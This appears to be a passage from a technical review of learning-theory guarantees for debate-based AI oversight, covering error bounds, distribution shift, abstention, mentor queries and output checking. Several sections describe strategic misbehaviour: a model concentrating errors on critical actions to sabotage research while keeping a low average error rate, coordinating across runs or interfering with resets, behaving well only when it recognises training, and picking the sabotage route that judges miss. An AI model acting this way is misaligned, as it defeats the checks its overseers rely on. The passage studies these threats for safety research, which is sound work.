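The term $\rho\varepsilon'T$ is the total loss from errors that debate doesn't correct. It averages $\rho\varepsilon'$ per decision, however long the system runs. More training with the same debates and judges doesn't reduce it, because the reward doesn't penalize these errors. Developers would need a better debate protocol or better judgements to lower $\varepsilon'$, or a safer deployment to lower $\rho$.

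For example, let $\rho = 1$, $k = 10$ and $\varepsilon' = 0.001$, and ignore the constants. After 10,000 decisions, the bound on the loss from adapting is 1,000 and the bound on the loss from uncorrected errors is 10. After 100 million decisions, both bounds are 100,000. After 10 billion, they are 1 million and 10 million. Retraining ten times as often would make the first bound ten times smaller but leave the second unchanged.

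### Random errors and chosen errors

The bound limits how many errors a system makes but not which decisions it gets wrong. At an error rate of 0.1%, a system that takes 100,000 actions makes about 100 errors. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if five particular actions are all wrong. If errors fall independently at random, the probability of this is $0.001^5 = 10^{-15}$. If the system can choose where to err, it can get all five wrong without exceeding the 0.1% error rate.

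Learning theory doesn't rule this out. A typical theorem bounds the total probability of the situations in which a model errs by $\varepsilon$. The five critical actions make up 0.005% of the total, so a model could fail on all of them and still meet a bound of 0.1%. According to UK AISI, standard learning theory treats failures as randomly distributed according to the data, while the worst case for safety is a model that strategically controls them. The assumption that errors are random therefore matters far more here than the exact value of $\varepsilon$.

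Errors can also coincide without any strategy. If all five actions depend on the same statistical test and the model misunderstands that test, the chance that all five go wrong could be close to 0.1% instead of $10^{-15}$.

Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be, and argue that sabotaging a piece of research would take at least $Z$ bad actions. A developer would then show that the agent is unlikely to take that many before the data centre resets. Suppose each run has 1,000 actions, $Z = 5$, and the average error rate is 0.1%. If errors occur independently, about 0.4% of runs would reach five errors. But if the agent makes five errors in every fifth run and none in the others, 20% of runs would reach five, with the same average error rate.

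The calculation also assumes that runs can't coordinate. Resets are meant to prevent this, but the agent might interfere with them, or separate runs might coordinate anyway because they come from the same model. Continued training could also make the agent more capable, so it needs fewer bad actions to succeed.

A different kind of training might make chosen errors less likely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) studies a predictor trained on how closely it matches an honest estimate, without regard to the consequences of its predictions. Such training would not directly select for the rare predictors whose errors cause harm, so harmful patterns of error could arise only by accident. The paper proves a bound on the probability that training gives to dangerous predictors. Debate rewards an argument for its effect on a judge, so it probably doesn't meet the condition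 that training ignore consequences.

### When deployment differs from training

A model with a low average error rate in training can also fail every time in a particular situation. If that situation makes up one in 10,000 training prompts, it adds only 0.01 percentage points to the average error rate. But if it makes up half of the prompts in deployment, the model is wrong at least half the time. More generally, if no situation is more than $C$ times as common in deployment as in training, an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in training can rise to at most $C\varepsilon$ in deployment. $C$ is infinite if deployment includes a situation that never occurred in training.

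Experiments show that bad behaviour can depend on context in this way. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on bad security advice, with some prompts presenting the advice as teaching material. They then tested the model on ordinary questions and on questions framed as preparation for a security class, because misbehaviour might appear only with that framing, and a developer who tested only ordinary questions could miss it. This hidden misbehaviour disappeared when the training answers came from the model itself. But when the training prompts didn't have the teaching frame, using the model's own answers didn't reduce its broader misbehaviour.

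#### What a developer can measure in advance

A classical bound shows which parts of this problem a developer can measure. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, states it for a trained classifier $h$ and a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate classifiers:

$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{test}}(h) \le \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{train}}(h) + \lambda + \mathrm{disc}.$$

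The discrepancy, $\mathrm{disc}$, is the largest increase, from training to deployment, in how often $h$ disagrees with any one candidate. A developer can estimate it from deployment inputs without knowing the right answers, though the computation may be infeasible. The other new term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of training and deployment error that any single candidate achieves. Estimating it generally requires correct answers from deployment.

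If training error is 0.1% and the discrepancy is 2%, the bound guarantees that deployment error is at most 2.1% plus $\lambda$. If one candidate is nearly perfect in both settings, $\lambda$ is close to zero. But if correct answers follow different rules in deployment and no candidate captures both sets, $\lambda$ could be 40%, and the deployment questions alone wouldn't reveal it.

Stavropoulos tightens this bound with a new measure, shift multiaccuracy error:

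$$\mathrm{SMAE} = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\Big(\Pr_{\mathrm{test}}[h \ne f] - \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{train}}(f)\Big).$$

Whenever $h$ is wrong in deployment, either it disagrees with $f$ or $f$ is wrong too. So the deployment error of $h$ is at most $\mathrm{SMAE} + \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{train}}(f) + \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{test}}(f)$ for every $f$, and choosing the $f$ that minimizes the sum of the last two terms gives $\mathrm{SMAE} + \lambda$. SMAE doesn't require correct answers from deployment, but the bound still includes $\lambda$.

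A learner can use such a measure to reject the deployment setting when it can't certify good performance there. This can take a lot of computation. For classifiers that separate $d$-dimensional data with a flat boundary, Stavropoulos proves that a broad family of algorithms needs $d^{\Omega(1/\varepsilon)}$ steps to meet the new standard, even when the training data follow a normal distribution. For a class as flexible as a large neural network, some candidate may nearly always fit the training data and disagree with the model elsewhere, so the learner might have to reject almost every new setting.

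*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) tries to extend the guarantee to new requirements. It treats the requirements that developers can test as samples from a larger family, each with its own loss, examples and passing mark. It then analyzes how many of them a learner must see to do well on the rest. The guarantee depends on how well the family represents what developers want, and it does not cover requirements outside the family.

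### Abstaining in unfamiliar situations

Another approach is to let the system abstain, by declining to answer or handing the decision to someone else. The theory for this is fairly strong but depends on demanding assumptions.

In *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) study a learner that classifies a stream of inputs, some drawn from a fixed distribution and others inserted by an adversary. The learner is penalized for every wrong answer, but it is penalized for abstaining only on inputs from the fixed distribution. It never finds out which inputs the adversary inserted.

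If the learner knows the ordinary distribution, it can keep track of how much remains undecided among the rules that fit its data. It abstains when both possible labels would leave a lot undecided, and otherwise picks the label that leaves more. If this label turns out to be wrong, the learner can rule out so much that its measure of what is undecided falls by at least a quarter. The measure starts below $(1+T)^d$ and can't fall below 1, so there are at most

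$$\frac{d\,\log(1+T)}{\log(4/3)}$$

mistakes. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class of rules can label in every possible way. With $d = 10$ and 100,000 inputs, the learner makes at most 400 mistakes and, on average, at most two unnecessary abstentions. If it doesn't know the distribution and the adversary fixes its inputs in advance, Blanchard and colleagues show that the best balance is on the order of $\sqrt{dT}$, or about 1,000 of each.

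The mistake bound holds whatever inputs the adversary chooses. It assumes that the adversary controls only those inputs, that the correct answers follow a fixed rule from a known class, and that the learner faithfully runs the designer's algorithm. The bound therefore doesn't address the concern in debate training, which is that the learner itself chooses where to be wrong. It also counts all mistakes equally, so all 400 could be serious.

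*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends abstention to sequences of actions. Its learner imitates an expert and can stop partway through a task. The learner has the expert's demonstrations from training and a record of the states the expert visits in the new environment, but not the expert's actions there. It chooses policies that fit the demonstrations, one to follow and a small set to serve as "validators", and stops as soon as any validator would act differently.

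A symmetry argument explains why a few validators are enough. If a challenger and 99 validators are drawn at random from the same distribution of policies, each of the 100 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the chosen policy on any given task. The challenger therefore disagrees before all the validators at most 1% of the time. A game-theoretic argument extends this to every policy that fits the demonstrations. With deterministic policies and a fixed limit on the total loss in a task, the number of demonstrations needed grows with $\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies, and doesn't depend on the length of the task. For a million policies and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is about 5,500 demonstrations, ignoring constants and further logarithms.

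The new environment can differ from the old one in any way, but the method needs an expert who has already worked there. Research beyond human ability may have no such expert. Goel and colleagues also count only the losses before the learner stops. A self-driving car can pull over in a blizzard, but stopping isn't always safe, for example halfway through surgery.

#### When one error is too many

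In a high-stakes setting, the average loss has to be far smaller. If a system takes 100,000 actions and should have a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the average risk per action can be at most about one in ten million. A bound of $\sqrt{T}$ isn't enough, because it lets the total expected damage keep growing.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore multiply the chances of getting through each round safely instead of adding up rewards. Their learner can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the standard online setting, a learner's regret and rate of asking can both approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes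 the basic idea as acting alone in states close to ones the mentor has advised on, and asking otherwise. This gives much stronger protection than the low-stakes bound, but the protection is limited by the mentor's judgement.

Tests with language models have involved less serious errors. In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025), a method that adjusts when to abstain kept its measure of risk near a target when the questions switched from one dataset to another, while a comparison method's risk rose sharply. When researchers replaced the first method's confidence score with noise half the time, its risk still moved towards the target, but more slowly, and it abstained more often.

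For debate, UK AISI asks whether an oversight method could abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee bounded regret, and says it knows of no earlier work on this. But abstaining during training removes the model's responses to the hard questions that overseers most need to learn about. And if the model itself decides when to abstain, a model that chooses where to make errors could answer confidently instead of abstaining.

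### Checking outputs and candidate actions

Buhl and colleagues plan extra checks for important outputs. Besides retraining on every answer and action, the developer trains a "checker" version of the model to assess each finished research paper. The checker debates the paper $n$ times, and people use the paper only if it passes every time.

If a false paper has a 10% chance of passing each debate, independently of the others, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing all five. But if 1% of false papers contain a flaw that the judges can't recognise, those papers pass every time, and more than 1% of false papers get through however many debates there are. More debates also make a sound paper more likely to be rejected, since one with a 95% chance of passing each debate passes all five only 77% of the time.

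For high-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues suggest having the agent propose many actions and running debates on them before it carries any out, so that the developer can discard the bad ones. UK AISI also mentions averaging over many outputs instead of relying on one. If each candidate had an independent 0.1% chance of being bad, ten candidates would all be bad once in $10^{30}$ cases. But if the model always errs in a particular situation, all ten would be bad there. Buhl and colleagues think filtering might keep the error rate low without retraining after the fact, but would not be enough to make the remaining errors harmless.

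Developers could also make training more like deployment. A method for finding contexts in which a model behaves badly might generate training prompts so similar to those in deployment that the model would meet few new situations there. This would help both with ordinary changes in the data and with a model that behaves well only when it recognises training. It would not cover contexts that the method missed.

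Judges can face unfamiliar situations too. In the online discussion of the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, one commenter worries that debates will lead simulated human judges to questions they can no longer judge well. A member of the team broadly agrees, and says the team is looking for protocols that report uncertainty when questions differ too much from those people usually get right. Such a protocol might abstain on the questions where people most need advice.

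### Whether judges catch the worst errors

Buhl and colleagues are also optimistic because they think judges may be less likely to miss more severe errors, in which case the errors that survive training would be mostly unimportant. This is plausible for honest mistakes. A reviewer may overlook a misspelt name in a research paper but is likely to notice that the main experiment never took place.

It is less plausible for a model that chooses its errors. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to sabotage a project and judges would catch 999 of them. A model that picked one at random would almost certainly be caught, but a model that knew the judges' weakness would pick the one they miss. Judges could be much better at catching severe errors than minor ones and still offer little protection against such a model.
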